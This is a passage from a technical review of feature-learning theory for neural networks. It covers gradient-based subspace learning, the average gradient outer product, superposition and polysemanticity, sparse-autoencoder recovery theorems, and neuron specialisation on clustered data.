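Even so, the network needs only on the order of d²r + dr^p examples, whereas methods with fixed features, including the NTK, need d^p. With d = 1,000, r = 2, p = 4 and the constants set to 1, that is about two million examples instead of a trillion. Learning a second target that depends on the same subspace then takes only about r^p examples, regardless of d, because the first layer doesn't need retraining. In a test with 10 input dimensions and a target of degree four, a network with 100 neurons reached almost zero excess error, while the random-feature and NTK models fitted only the quadratic part.

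The proof requires H to have rank r, so that the first gradients cover the whole subspace. Damian and colleagues show that some targets without this property are much harder for gradient-based learners. By a heuristic argument, these learners need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn such targets.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, keep the linear part of the target and let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion. The first gradient is then nearly rank one. Every neuron moves along the same line, given by the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, and the distance it moves is proportional to its output weight. This line approximates β, the direction of the target's linear part.

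Their formulas imply that a layer can align closely with β while its individual neurons hardly do. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, examples are plentiful, and the step makes a rank-one change of size 2 to the weight matrix, whose weight vectors start with length 1. The layer's leading singular vector, the direction its weight vectors jointly emphasise most, then has a cosine of 0.87 with β. A typical neuron has a cosine of about 0.07, against 0.03 by chance. Ba and colleagues prove that, at this moderate learning rate, the new features improve on random ones but cannot beat the best linear model of the raw inputs. With a learning rate larger by a factor of √N, where N is the number of neurons, the features can beat that model for some single-index targets.

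*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) connects the two analyses. If the target has a linear part, one step learns a single direction, however many examples there are. If the lowest-degree part of the target has degree ℓ > 1, one step can learn every direction once the number of examples reaches order d^ℓ. Damian and colleagues remove the linear part, so their analysis falls under the case ℓ = 2.

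### A matrix that ignores the choice of neurons

To test the subspace view on real data, researchers need a way to measure which directions matter without knowing U. One candidate is the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a trained network f:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input coordinate. If f is a multi-index function, its gradient always lies in the subspace of inputs that f depends on, so the AGOP is zero in every direction orthogonal to that subspace.

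*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Neural Feature Ansatz, which states that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP) taken with respect to the layer's input. The rows of W are the neurons' weight vectors w_i, so WᵀW = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ. Replacing W by QW, where Q is any rotation, mixes the neurons but leaves WᵀW unchanged. The matrix therefore shows which input directions a layer uses and how strongly, but not how those directions are divided among the neurons.

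Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular tasks. After they subtracted the starting weights from W, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layer of networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces, it was above 0.97. The matrices can also reveal a feature that a person can name, without anyone examining individual neurons. In a network trained to detect lipstick, both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered accuracy by 27.22 percentage points, while giving every photograph the same person's lips lowered it by 3.66.

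A two-dimensional example shows how WᵀW can be right when the neurons are not. Let the target be f(x) = 2x_1² + x_2², take x_1 and x_2 as the features, and let each neuron square its inner product with the input. Two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0.71) and (1, −0.71) compute

(x_1 + 0.71x_2)² + (x_1 − 0.71x_2)² = 2x_1² + x_2²,

which is exactly the target. WᵀW is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the AGOP has entries 16 and 4, and its square root has entries 4 and 2, which is proportional to WᵀW. (The ansatz often includes such a power.) Yet both neurons have a cosine of 0.82 with the first feature and 0.58, in absolute value, with the second. The eigenvectors of WᵀW, the directions it stretches without turning, are still the two features.

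If the target were x_1² + x_2², WᵀW would stretch every direction equally, so even its eigenvectors would not identify the features. The example also depends on the squaring, which makes the output equal to xᵀWᵀWx. Rotating the neurons therefore does not change the output, unlike in a ReLU layer.

### Why the two matrices come to match

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, begin with the chain rule, which gives

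AGOP = WᵀKW.

K is the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the neurons' inner products with the input. If K were the identity matrix, WᵀW would automatically match the AGOP. In a test with the target x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1, K was far from the identity, but their cosine still reached 0.93. When the researchers kept K's eigenvalues and randomised its eigenvectors, the cosine fell to 0.53. A cosine around 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz, but 0.93 shows that the weights had aligned with K.

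To explain the alignment, they separate the change in the weights, W̄ = W − W_0, from the starting weights W_0. At the start of training, W̄ᵀW̄ and W̄ᵀKW̄ are both zero, and so are their first derivatives in time. Their second derivatives are

2XᵀRTRX and 2XᵀRT²RX.

The rows of X are the inputs, R is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the loss, and T compares the gradients for each pair of examples. The two expressions differ only by one factor of T. Since T and T² have the same eigenvectors, the two matrices often start to grow in similar directions.

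Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the cosine between the second derivatives tends to 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, provided that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and the target has a linear part. In the proof, a matrix of ones dominates T, so both derivatives approach multiples of Xᵀy yᵀX, where y is the list of labels. The vector Xᵀy is the single direction of Ba and colleagues' first step. The theorem explains how the match begins, but it does not show that WᵀW contains the whole subspace after training.

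The match also depends on the starting weights. When those weights were large, ordinary training left WᵀW close to the identity, and the AGOP showed the relevant directions only faintly. Beaglehole and colleagues restored the match by fixing the length of each layer's update, using long steps for the first layer and very short ones for the others. They also constructed data on which the two second derivatives are poorly correlated.

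Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with an exact identity. If training with a weight penalty λ has converged, the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i (∇_h ℓ_i) h_iᵀ,

where h_i is the layer's input for example i and ∇_h ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. They show that in some kernel models the formula resembles the AGOP, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works.

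They also construct a case in which it fails. The target is 0.02x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, and nearly all inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to x_1 and x_2, so they dominate the AGOP. But to fit the rare other inputs, the network must learn x_3x_4, whose coefficient is 50 times as large, and it puts most of its weight on x_3 and x_4. The AGOP's cosine with WᵀW was below 0.068, while the exact formula's reached 0.994.

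Even where the ansatz holds, the right power of the AGOP can vary. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that it is ½ for linear networks with two layers, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive 1/L for linear networks with L layers. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), simple proportionality failed for ReLU networks, though the experiment did not test other powers. Between 83 and 90 per cent of the AGOP lay in the true subspace, but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared length of the weights did. A network's output can thus depend mostly on the true subspace even when at least half of the squared length of its weights lies outside it.

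### Learning the matrix without neurons

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to build a learning method that has no neurons, the Recursive Feature Machine. It uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))).

The constant γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and M sets how much each direction counts. The method starts with M equal to the identity, so all directions count equally. It fits a predictor to the training data with this kernel, computes the predictor's AGOP, uses the result as the new M, and repeats. Directions that affect the prediction count more in the next round.

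On the 121 tabular tasks, the method reached an average accuracy of 85.4 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same type of kernel with a fixed M and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of WᵀW in the first layer of a trained network. This is the best practical evidence for the subspace view, because it shows that a method without neurons can learn useful features on these tasks. The neurons of a trained network could still have individual meanings, since M would be the same whether or not they did.

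Later work has found limits. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in its setting, the share of a fitted kernel predictor's AGOP in the relevant subspace tends to zero, even when the AGOP is averaged over unlimited fresh inputs, so the next round would have almost nothing to amplify. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the method to narrow its gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

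### Gradient features as a middle position

In *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, neurons move towards directions that the early gradients supply, and these may be a few separate directions or a whole subspace. For a neuron with weight vector w and threshold b, the framework defines the simplified gradient vector

G(w, b) = E[y x · 1(⟨w, x⟩ > b)],

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 otherwise. G is the average of the inputs that make the neuron fire, weighted by their labels. Up to scale and sign, it is the direction of the neuron's first step.

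A unit vector D is a gradient feature if a random starting neuron produces, with probability at least p, a G that is long enough and lies in a narrow cone around D or −D. The main theorem guarantees that the trained network's loss is almost as low as that of the best small network whose weight vectors are all gradient features. The required number of neurons grows in proportion to 1/p, because some neurons must land in the cone for each of the small network's weight vectors.

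When the inputs come from three Gaussian clusters, the vectors G fall into three cones, one around each cluster centre, and each neuron gets a direction that a person could name. A 2026 result shows that a single global subspace can be inefficient. For Damian and colleagues' targets, G is approximately proportional to Hw, so the gradient features fill the subspace. If the linear part of the target dominates, nearly every G points along β.

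Because of the factor 1/p, a layer that learns only the subspace needs far more neurons as r grows. Suppose H stretches all directions in the subspace equally, and a useful neuron needs a cosine of at least 0.98 with a given direction. In a plane, about one random neuron in eight qualifies, but in ten dimensions only about one in eight million does. Fewer neurons are enough if later training turns them towards particular directions. Zhou and Ge (2024) prove in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features* that it can do so when the target is itself a small ReLU network.

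## The view that neurons mix features and meaningful directions lie between them

In the alignment theorems, a layer has more neurons than the data has features, so every feature can have its own neuron. A language model may need to represent far more features than it has neurons in any layer, because text contains so many names, topics and turns of phrase. According to the superposition hypothesis, training then stores the features as overlapping directions, and many neurons contribute to several of them.

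A stored feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, whereas an M_j is a direction in the space of the layer's inputs. Each entry of a feature's direction gives how much the feature changes one neuron's output. A feature has a neuron to itself if its direction has only one nonzero entry and no other feature changes that neuron's output.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress n feature values, x, into m < n numbers, h, and then restore them:

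h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. When five features of unequal importance were always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each occurred in 5 per cent of inputs, the network stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

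Suppose the five directions have length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the outputs are the cosines of the angles between feature 1's direction and each of the five directions: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the negative outputs into zero, so they cause no error. The outputs for feature 1's two neighbours remain at 0.31 when they should be zero. A negative bias can remove this error but also lowers the output for feature 1, so the trained networks combined a slight negative bias with longer vectors.

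Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1. Each contributes −0.81 to the other's output, so both outputs fall to 0.19. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output of 0.62 is the largest of the five.

Sparsity determines how often such errors occur. If each of the five features occurs in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in 2.3 per cent of inputs. If each occurs in half of inputs, two or more coincide in 81 per cent. At the lower rate, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value for the other three.

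*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a smaller case exactly. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Errors occur only when both are present, so the total error is 2p². Storing one feature and outputting zero for the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but above p = 0.5, sharing increases the error.

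In larger layers, many more features can share the neurons. Shi and colleagues review results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of n features are active at once, sparse optimization can recover them from on the order of k log(n/k) neurons. With a million features, 50 of them active, and the constant set to 1, this takes about 500 neurons. A single linear readout that works for every combination needs more neurons, on the order of k² log n in the known constructions, or about 35,000 in this example.

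### From shared directions to mixed neurons

If feature 1 in the pentagon lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's weights on the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The cosine between these weights and feature 1, the neuron's best match, is only 0.63. But the hidden layer in this model is linear, so its axes have no special meaning.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In networks with ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several as the features became sparser, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Superposition therefore does not imply that every neuron mixes features. Some neuron studies from 2026 found less mixing in trained language models than the superposition hypothesis suggests.

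The starting bias also affects whether neurons mix features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), when training started from a negative bias, many neurons each came to represent a single feature, even in layers with fewer neurons than features, and the loss was no higher. A negative bias acts as a positive threshold, which Allen-Zhu and Li and Wen and Li both use to separate features.

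### Mixing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also mix features when the layer has plenty of neurons to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, analyses a network like the one above, but without biases and with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty of strength λ on the size of the activations.

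If we ignore interference between features, a weight of size c in a feature's list grows at the rate

dc/dt = (1 − L²)c − λ,

where L is the length of the list. Growth per unit of weight is (1 − L²) − λ/c, which is higher for larger weights. The largest weight therefore pulls ahead, the penalty removes the others, and the feature usually ends up on the neuron that happened to respond to it most at the start.

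In a layer of m neurons, two features start with the same best neuron with probability 1/m. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features, so in a layer of 10,000 neurons about 50 pairs share a best neuron. If the two features' weights on that neuron have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false outputs are negative and the ReLU removes them, so both features can stay. About half of the 50 pairs should therefore remain together, leaving about 25 mixed neurons even though the layer has 9,000 more neurons than features. Simulations with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this prediction.

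The result may depend on the data, in which no two features ever occur together, so sharing a neuron never causes an error. If two features that share a neuron did occur together, their opposite contributions would cancel and the network would miss both. A commenter on the report predicted that mixing would largely disappear if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing.

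The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If superposition causes the mixing | If accident causes the mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Add neurons | Mixing can end once there are as many neurons as features | Mixing can persist until the number of neurons is about the square of the number of features |
| Train again from new random weights | Correlations in the data favour similar groupings | Different features share neurons |
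| Give each neuron one feature at the same width | The network usually has to drop features, which raises the loss | The loss need not rise |

Removing accidental mixing of 1,000 features only by widening the network would take about a million neurons. To use fewer, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Each copy might then specialise in one of the features.

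Both causes can operate in the same network. Some apparent mixing may have neither cause, because a neuron can respond to a word form with several meanings, such as "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows that such responses can distort measures of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, inspecting the neurons one by one will not separate them. Researchers therefore train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations recorded from the first. Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

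z_m = ReLU(⟨w_m, x⟩ − b_m), x̂ = Σ_m z_m d_m.

Each neuron of the autoencoder, often called a latent, has a weight vector w_m that detects a direction and an output vector d_m that adds a direction to the reconstruction x̂. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than x has dimensions. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most latents at zero. To keep them at zero, the L1 method penalizes the sum of the activations z_m, while TopK keeps only the K largest.

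For the pentagon, an autoencoder could have five latents whose weight vectors point to the five corners. With a threshold of 0.31, a single feature of value 1 would activate only its own latent, although the original layer has just two neurons.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic brought the method wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, where one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their autoencoder split the layer's activity into more than 4,000 features, including DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which were which rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's output predictably. Autoencoders with more latents found finer distinctions, so the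 number of features depended partly on the number of latents the researchers chose. Nobody knew the true features, so the researchers could not test whether the autoencoder had recovered them.

### When the data determine the features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that an autoencoder can recover the true features if the activations follow a certain model. They write the data as

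X = HV.

Each row of X is one activation vector, each row of V is one of n features, and H contains the coefficients. This is the sparse coding model without noise, but the coefficients cannot be negative and there may be more features than dimensions. The theorem assumes that:

- Each input contains at most s features, where s stays constant as n grows, and its squared coefficients add up to 1.
- A feature's average coefficient in the inputs that contain it does not shrink as n grows.
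- Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that contain any given other feature is far below 1/√n. With 10,000 features, that means far below 1 per cent.
- The cosine between any two features tends to zero.

Chen and colleagues first ask whether such data determine the features at all. X stays the same if the features are reordered, or if one is doubled and its coefficients are halved. A feature can also split into several directions that add up to it. They call V *ε-identifiable* if these are the only ambiguities, apart from small errors. This means that for any other factorization H′V′ that meets the assumptions, the rows of V′ form separate groups, one per feature, and some weighted sum of each group's rows, with no negative weights, has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with its feature. They prove that their assumptions guarantee this, with ε tending to zero.

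Recovery by training means something stricter. For every feature, a single autoencoder neuron must have a cosine with it that tends to 1.

### How the autoencoder's neurons find them

Their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, directly controls how often each neuron fires. Gradient descent trains the weights, but a separate rule sets the thresholds. Every 50 steps, the algorithm raises the threshold of any neuron that fires more often than its target and lowers the threshold of any neuron that rarely fires. By default, ten groups of neurons have targets between 10 and 0.1 per cent, so that some suit common features and others rare ones.

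The theorem covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed threshold b, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and features whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers. The autoencoder's output is scaled down to nearly zero, so no neuron affects another's training. Each training step then takes the inputs on which a neuron fired, weights them by how strongly it fired, adds them to the neuron's weight vector, and rescales that vector to length 1.

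As in the proofs for classifiers, the random start supplies the initial lead. With M neurons, every feature v_i has a neuron of its own that satisfies

⟨w, v_i⟩ ≥ (1 − ε)√(2 log(M/n)),

while its correlation with every other feature is at most (1 + ε)√(4 log n) in size. The first bound exceeds the second only if M is larger than about n³. Take 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and a trillion neurons. Leaving out ε, the neuron's correlation with its own feature is at least 6.4, and with any other at most 5.3. The features have a length of about 22, so these correlations correspond to cosines of 0.29 and 0.24.

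With a threshold, this lead makes the neuron fire selectively for its own feature. If each input contains three features with coefficients of 1/√3, the neuron's own feature contributes at least 3.7 to the neuron's inner product with the input, and any other feature contributes at most 3.0, so a threshold of 3.4 lies between the two.

Let α_t be the neuron's cosine with its feature after t steps. If all features are equally common, and we leave out noise and small corrections, the proof gives the rule

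1/α_t ≈ 1 + (p/(ρd)) · 1/α_{t−1}.

p is the probability that a Gaussian random number exceeds the threshold, ρ is the share of inputs that contain the feature, and d is the number of dimensions. In the example, p is about 0.0003 and ρ is 0.003, so the factor p/(ρd) is about 0.0002. The cosine rises from 0.29 to above 0.99 in one step because the inputs that contain the feature dominate the update.

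Training uses the same data at every step, so the weights come to depend on V. The proof shows that a few steps involve only a few combinations of V's rows and columns. The rest of V is as random as before, which keeps the neuron's inner products with the inputs nearly Gaussian.

The full theorem requires three main conditions:

- **Width:** M must be at least about n(1/p)^(1/h²), where h is a coefficient that the feature reaches in a sizeable share of the inputs that contain it.
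- **Threshold:** p must be well above 1/n, but well below both d/n and a second limit that depends on how the coefficients vary.
- **Balance:** every feature must be almost as common as the most common one, up to powers of log n.

If the learning rate is also large enough, then after a constant number of steps, with probability at least 1 − n^(−4ε), every feature has its own neuron whose cosine with that feature is at least 1 − o(1). Here o(1) is an error that tends to zero as n grows.

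The theorem assumes that the language model's activations are sparse sums of features, and proves that the neurons of the second network, the autoencoder, align with those features. The language model's own neurons may still mix every feature, so the theorem is not evidence that ordinary training aligns them with features.

### What the experiments add

In synthetic tests with n = 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the rate at which features occurred together approached 1/√n, or about 6 per cent, as the theory predicts. When half the features were rarer than the rest, the single-group version recovered far fewer of the rare ones once their frequency relative to the rest fell below 0.3. The grouped version still recovered a good share of them below 0.1.

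For 384 features, three per input and p = 0.01, the formula requires a width of about 380 million neurons, but Chen and colleagues succeeded with about 1,000. They attribute the difference to their assumption that neurons train independently. In a real autoencoder, once one neuron reconstructs a feature, that feature largely disappears from the remaining error, so training does little to push other neurons toward it.

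They also trained autoencoders with 66,000 neurons on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal sparsity, their method reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than L1. The true features were unknown, so they measured whether runs from different random starts found the same directions. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but L1 was more consistent than their method in three of four comparisons. Runs that recover the true features would agree, but agreement doesn't prove recovery, because different runs can make the same mistake.

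### Objections to autoencoders

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues in which even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues' theorem partly addresses this problem by identifying conditions under which training succeeds, but they acknowledge that it is hard to check on real data whether the features are nearly perpendicular.

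Board games allow a more direct test because researchers know the state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, then measured how well single latents identified properties of the board. The best autoencoder scored 0.48, while linear classifiers trained with labels scored 0.98. The information was present in the activations, but single latents captured only part of it. Combining latents that each reliably indicated a property gave a score of 0.85 for reconstructing the board.

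Autoencoders have also done poorly as practical tools. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods were better at detecting concepts and steering a model's output. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even with scarce or noisy data. Shi and colleagues reply that such comparisons measure usefulness, not whether a latent matches a feature. High scores do not establish a match either, because autoencoders with partly random, untrained weights score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

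Training an autoencoder to minimise reconstruction error can also make it use latents for directions that hardly matter to the model. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the largest variance at one site had almost no effect on the output after the first position in the text. A standard autoencoder used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Changing the training objective can therefore reduce the problem.

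Even a correct list of features would not fully explain how a network computes. In the pentagon, feature 1 has a weight of 0.31 on each neighbour's output only because their directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example at a time.

Features that often occur together pose a problem for the recovery theorem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that they can lead an autoencoder to mix features, because training must keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents low. If one latent represents a frequent pair, then one latent is active instead of two whenever both features occur. The features do not have to be correlated, since two features that each occur independently in 90 per cent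 of inputs occur together in 81 per cent.

The assumptions of Chen and colleagues' theorem exclude pairs of features that occur together. When there was room, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used perpendicular directions for such features, which prevents interference between them. But an autoencoder may still merge two of them into one latent, because a latent that points between their directions can reconstruct much of both.

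## Clustered data as a test between a shared subspace and specialised neurons

When labels depend on only a few directions, a layer can predict well by finding the space they span or by giving each direction its own neurons, so accuracy alone does not separate the two views. Clustered data can separate them. Suppose the inputs fall into K clusters, and the label in cluster c depends on a single direction v_c:

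y = g_c(⟨v_c, x⟩) for every input x in cluster c.

Within each cluster c, the task depends only on one direction, v_c. Across the whole data set, the directions v_1, …, v_K can span K dimensions, so a subspace that contains them all may have almost as many dimensions as the input space. Finding that subspace then helps very little. Pairing each cluster with its own direction is more useful, and a neuron can do this if its weight vector combines the cluster's centre with v_c.

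### Four clusters in a plane

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, analyse data in four clusters centred at μ_1, −μ_1, μ_2 and −μ_2, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular unit vectors. Inputs near ±μ_1 are labelled 1 and inputs near ±μ_2 are labelled −1, though an adversary may flip a small fraction of the labels. No linear classifier beats guessing on this arrangement, known as XOR. Four ReLU neurons, one per centre, can solve the task by computing |⟨μ_1, x⟩| − |⟨μ_2, x⟩|.

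The proof defines a set of neurons J_μ for each centre μ. A neuron belongs to J_μ if its output weight has the right sign for that cluster and its initial cosine with μ is at least a small constant times 1/√d. Cosines between random directions typically have this size, so the four sets together contain nearly all the neurons.

At first, a neuron in J_μ fires only slightly more often on its own cluster than on the opposite one. Suppose it fires on 60 per cent of the inputs near μ_1 and 40 per cent of those near −μ_1. Both clusters have the label 1, so the gradient step adds all of these inputs to the weights with the same sign. They partly cancel, leaving a surplus along μ_1. Because the starting weights are tiny, one large step raises the cosine between the weights and μ_1 from order 1/√d to a constant that does not shrink with d.

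From then on, the *neuron alignment condition* holds, meaning that for every centre μ, each neuron in J_μ fires on all training inputs around μ and on none around −μ.

This condition does not cover the other two clusters, and Frei and colleagues give an example in which it holds but the network misclassifies them. Suppose the neurons with positive output weights point along ±(μ_1 + 100μ_2) and the others along ±μ_2. The network then behaves like |⟨μ_1 + 100μ_2, x⟩| − |⟨μ_2, x⟩|, which equals 99 at μ_2, where it should be negative. The proof therefore adds an *almost-orthogonality* condition, which caps the correlation of the μ_1 neurons with μ_2 at a small fixed level, and vice versa. An induction shows that both conditions hold for a fixed number of further steps, after which training stops. The network then gives every training input its true label, including those that the adversary mislabelled.

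The four centres lie in one plane, so a small shared subspace contains everything relevant to this task, but the neurons settle near particular directions within it. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves a similar result for the label −x_1x_2, with coordinates of 1 or −1 and ordinary training of both layers. The dominant neurons grow along the diagonals of the plane spanned by the first two coordinates. After the single gradient step that Damian and colleagues analysed, neurons trained on a product of two coordinates still pointed at random angles in that plane, so the preference for the diagonals comes from longer training.

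### Early alignment from small starting weights

As in the first phase of Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, small starting weights keep the network's output close to zero for a while, so the neurons move independently. A neuron's direction w climbs the correlation objective

C(w) = Σ_i y_i ReLU(⟨w, x_i⟩)

if its output weight is positive, and descends it if the output weight is negative. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) describes the result as a two-step process. The weight vectors first align with certain directions while the training error barely changes, and only then does the error fall.

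Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, bound the time neurons take to align when inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have negative ones. Every neuron ends up firing on exactly the inputs of one class, or on none. With its unspecified constants set to 1, the theorem would require starting weights on a scale of around 10^−632 for 100 inputs whose pairwise cosines are at least 0.1 in absolute value. However, the researchers also saw alignment in experiments on handwritten digits with ordinary small starting weights.

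In that example, neurons align with whole classes, not finer features. During early alignment, neurons move towards the peaks and troughs of C, so whether they specialise depends on where these lie for the given data.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove alignment for much more general data, if the objective has no saddle points. They also give a simple data set on which alignment does harm. The neurons move away from directions that the network needs later, and training converges to a point that is not a global minimum, even with infinitely many neurons.

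Such a proof locates the peaks of C, shows that an isolated neuron reaches one of them from a random start, and then shows that a neuron in the full network follows nearly the same path. Unlike the proofs for sparse features, it does not need a list of bounds that hold at every training step. But the comparison with an isolated neuron fails once the network's output becomes large. Stage-by-stage induction can continue after neurons begin to interact, as in the later phases of Allen-Zhu and Li's proof and of Wen and Li's. Glasgow combines the two methods. She treats neurons as independent while the network's output is small, then uses induction to show that the useful part of the weights stays dominant.

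Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) note in *Compressive Sensing* that theory about which solutions gradient training favours still comes mainly from simplified models, such as linear and two-layer networks.

### Why each neuron chooses one cluster

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, apply the landscape method to clusters that each have their own predictive direction. Their Theorem 1 uses K equally common clusters in 2K dimensions. The centres μ_1, …, μ_K lie along the first K axes and the predictive directions v_1, …, v_K along the other K. Inputs spread around their centre with variance 1 in every direction, and the label in cluster c is

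y = h_3(⟨v_c, x⟩), where h_3(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6.

The centres are only √2 apart, so the clusters overlap heavily and an input's cluster often cannot be identified from the input alone. Training never uses the cluster labels.

The network has one layer of m ReLU neurons without biases. Their input weights start in random directions with small length ε, and their output weights start at zero. Training follows the population gradient of the squared error in infinitesimally small steps.

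For a neuron with unit direction w, let b_c = ⟨w, μ_c⟩ and ρ_c = ⟨w, v_c⟩. Abedsoltan and colleagues show that the neuron's average correlation with the label is

Φ(w) = −(1/(K√6)) Σ_c b_c φ(b_c) ρ_c³,

where φ is the standard normal density. A cluster contributes to the sum only if the neuron has a component along both its centre and its predictive direction.

The output weight immediately takes the sign of Φ at the neuron's starting direction. The neuron then climbs Φ if that sign is positive and descends Φ if it is negative. Either way, the absolute value of Φ never falls, so the sign never changes.

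A neuron could in principle come to rest at a point that mixes two clusters, with ρ_1 and ρ_2 both nonzero. But shifting a little squared length between ρ_1 and ρ_2 in either direction, with every other component fixed, leaves the size of Φ unchanged to first order and increases it to second order, so even the slightest imbalance grows. At a resting point split between two clusters, the size of Φ is only about 53 per cent of its value at a one-cluster peak.

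There are finitely many such mixed points, and the starting directions that lead to them have probability zero. Almost every neuron therefore converges to a peak that involves one cluster. Up to signs, each peak has the form

w = 0.89 v_c ± 0.46 μ_c.

The neuron lies in the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction, at a specific angle, and does not point along either feature alone. This kind of specialisation is weaker than a cosine near 1 with a single feature, but much stronger than alignment with a subspace shared by all clusters.

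The remaining step is to return from isolated neurons to the network. Each neuron's input and output weights are of order ε, so over a fixed time T the whole network's output is at most of order mε². This limits how strongly the neurons disturb one another. Small disturbances can compound, and Grönwall's inequality bounds the damage. If D(t) is the largest distance between a real neuron's path and its isolated counterpart, the proof shows that

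D(t) ≤ ℓ ∫₀ᵗ D(s) ds + C mε² t,

and the inequality then gives D(t) ≤ C T e^(ℓT) mε² up to time T. The constant ℓ measures how sensitive the paths are to small changes. With ℓ = 1 and T = 20, the exponential factor is about 485 million, but it does not depend on ε, so sufficiently small starting weights still keep the paths together.

Theorem 1 concludes that for any tolerance δ there is a time at which every neuron has a cosine of at least √(1 − δ²) with the plane of its chosen cluster, if ε is small enough. Since the clusters are interchangeable and the starting directions are independent, each neuron chooses uniformly at random. A given cluster goes unchosen with probability at most e^(−m/K), so a width of

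m ≥ K log(K/η)

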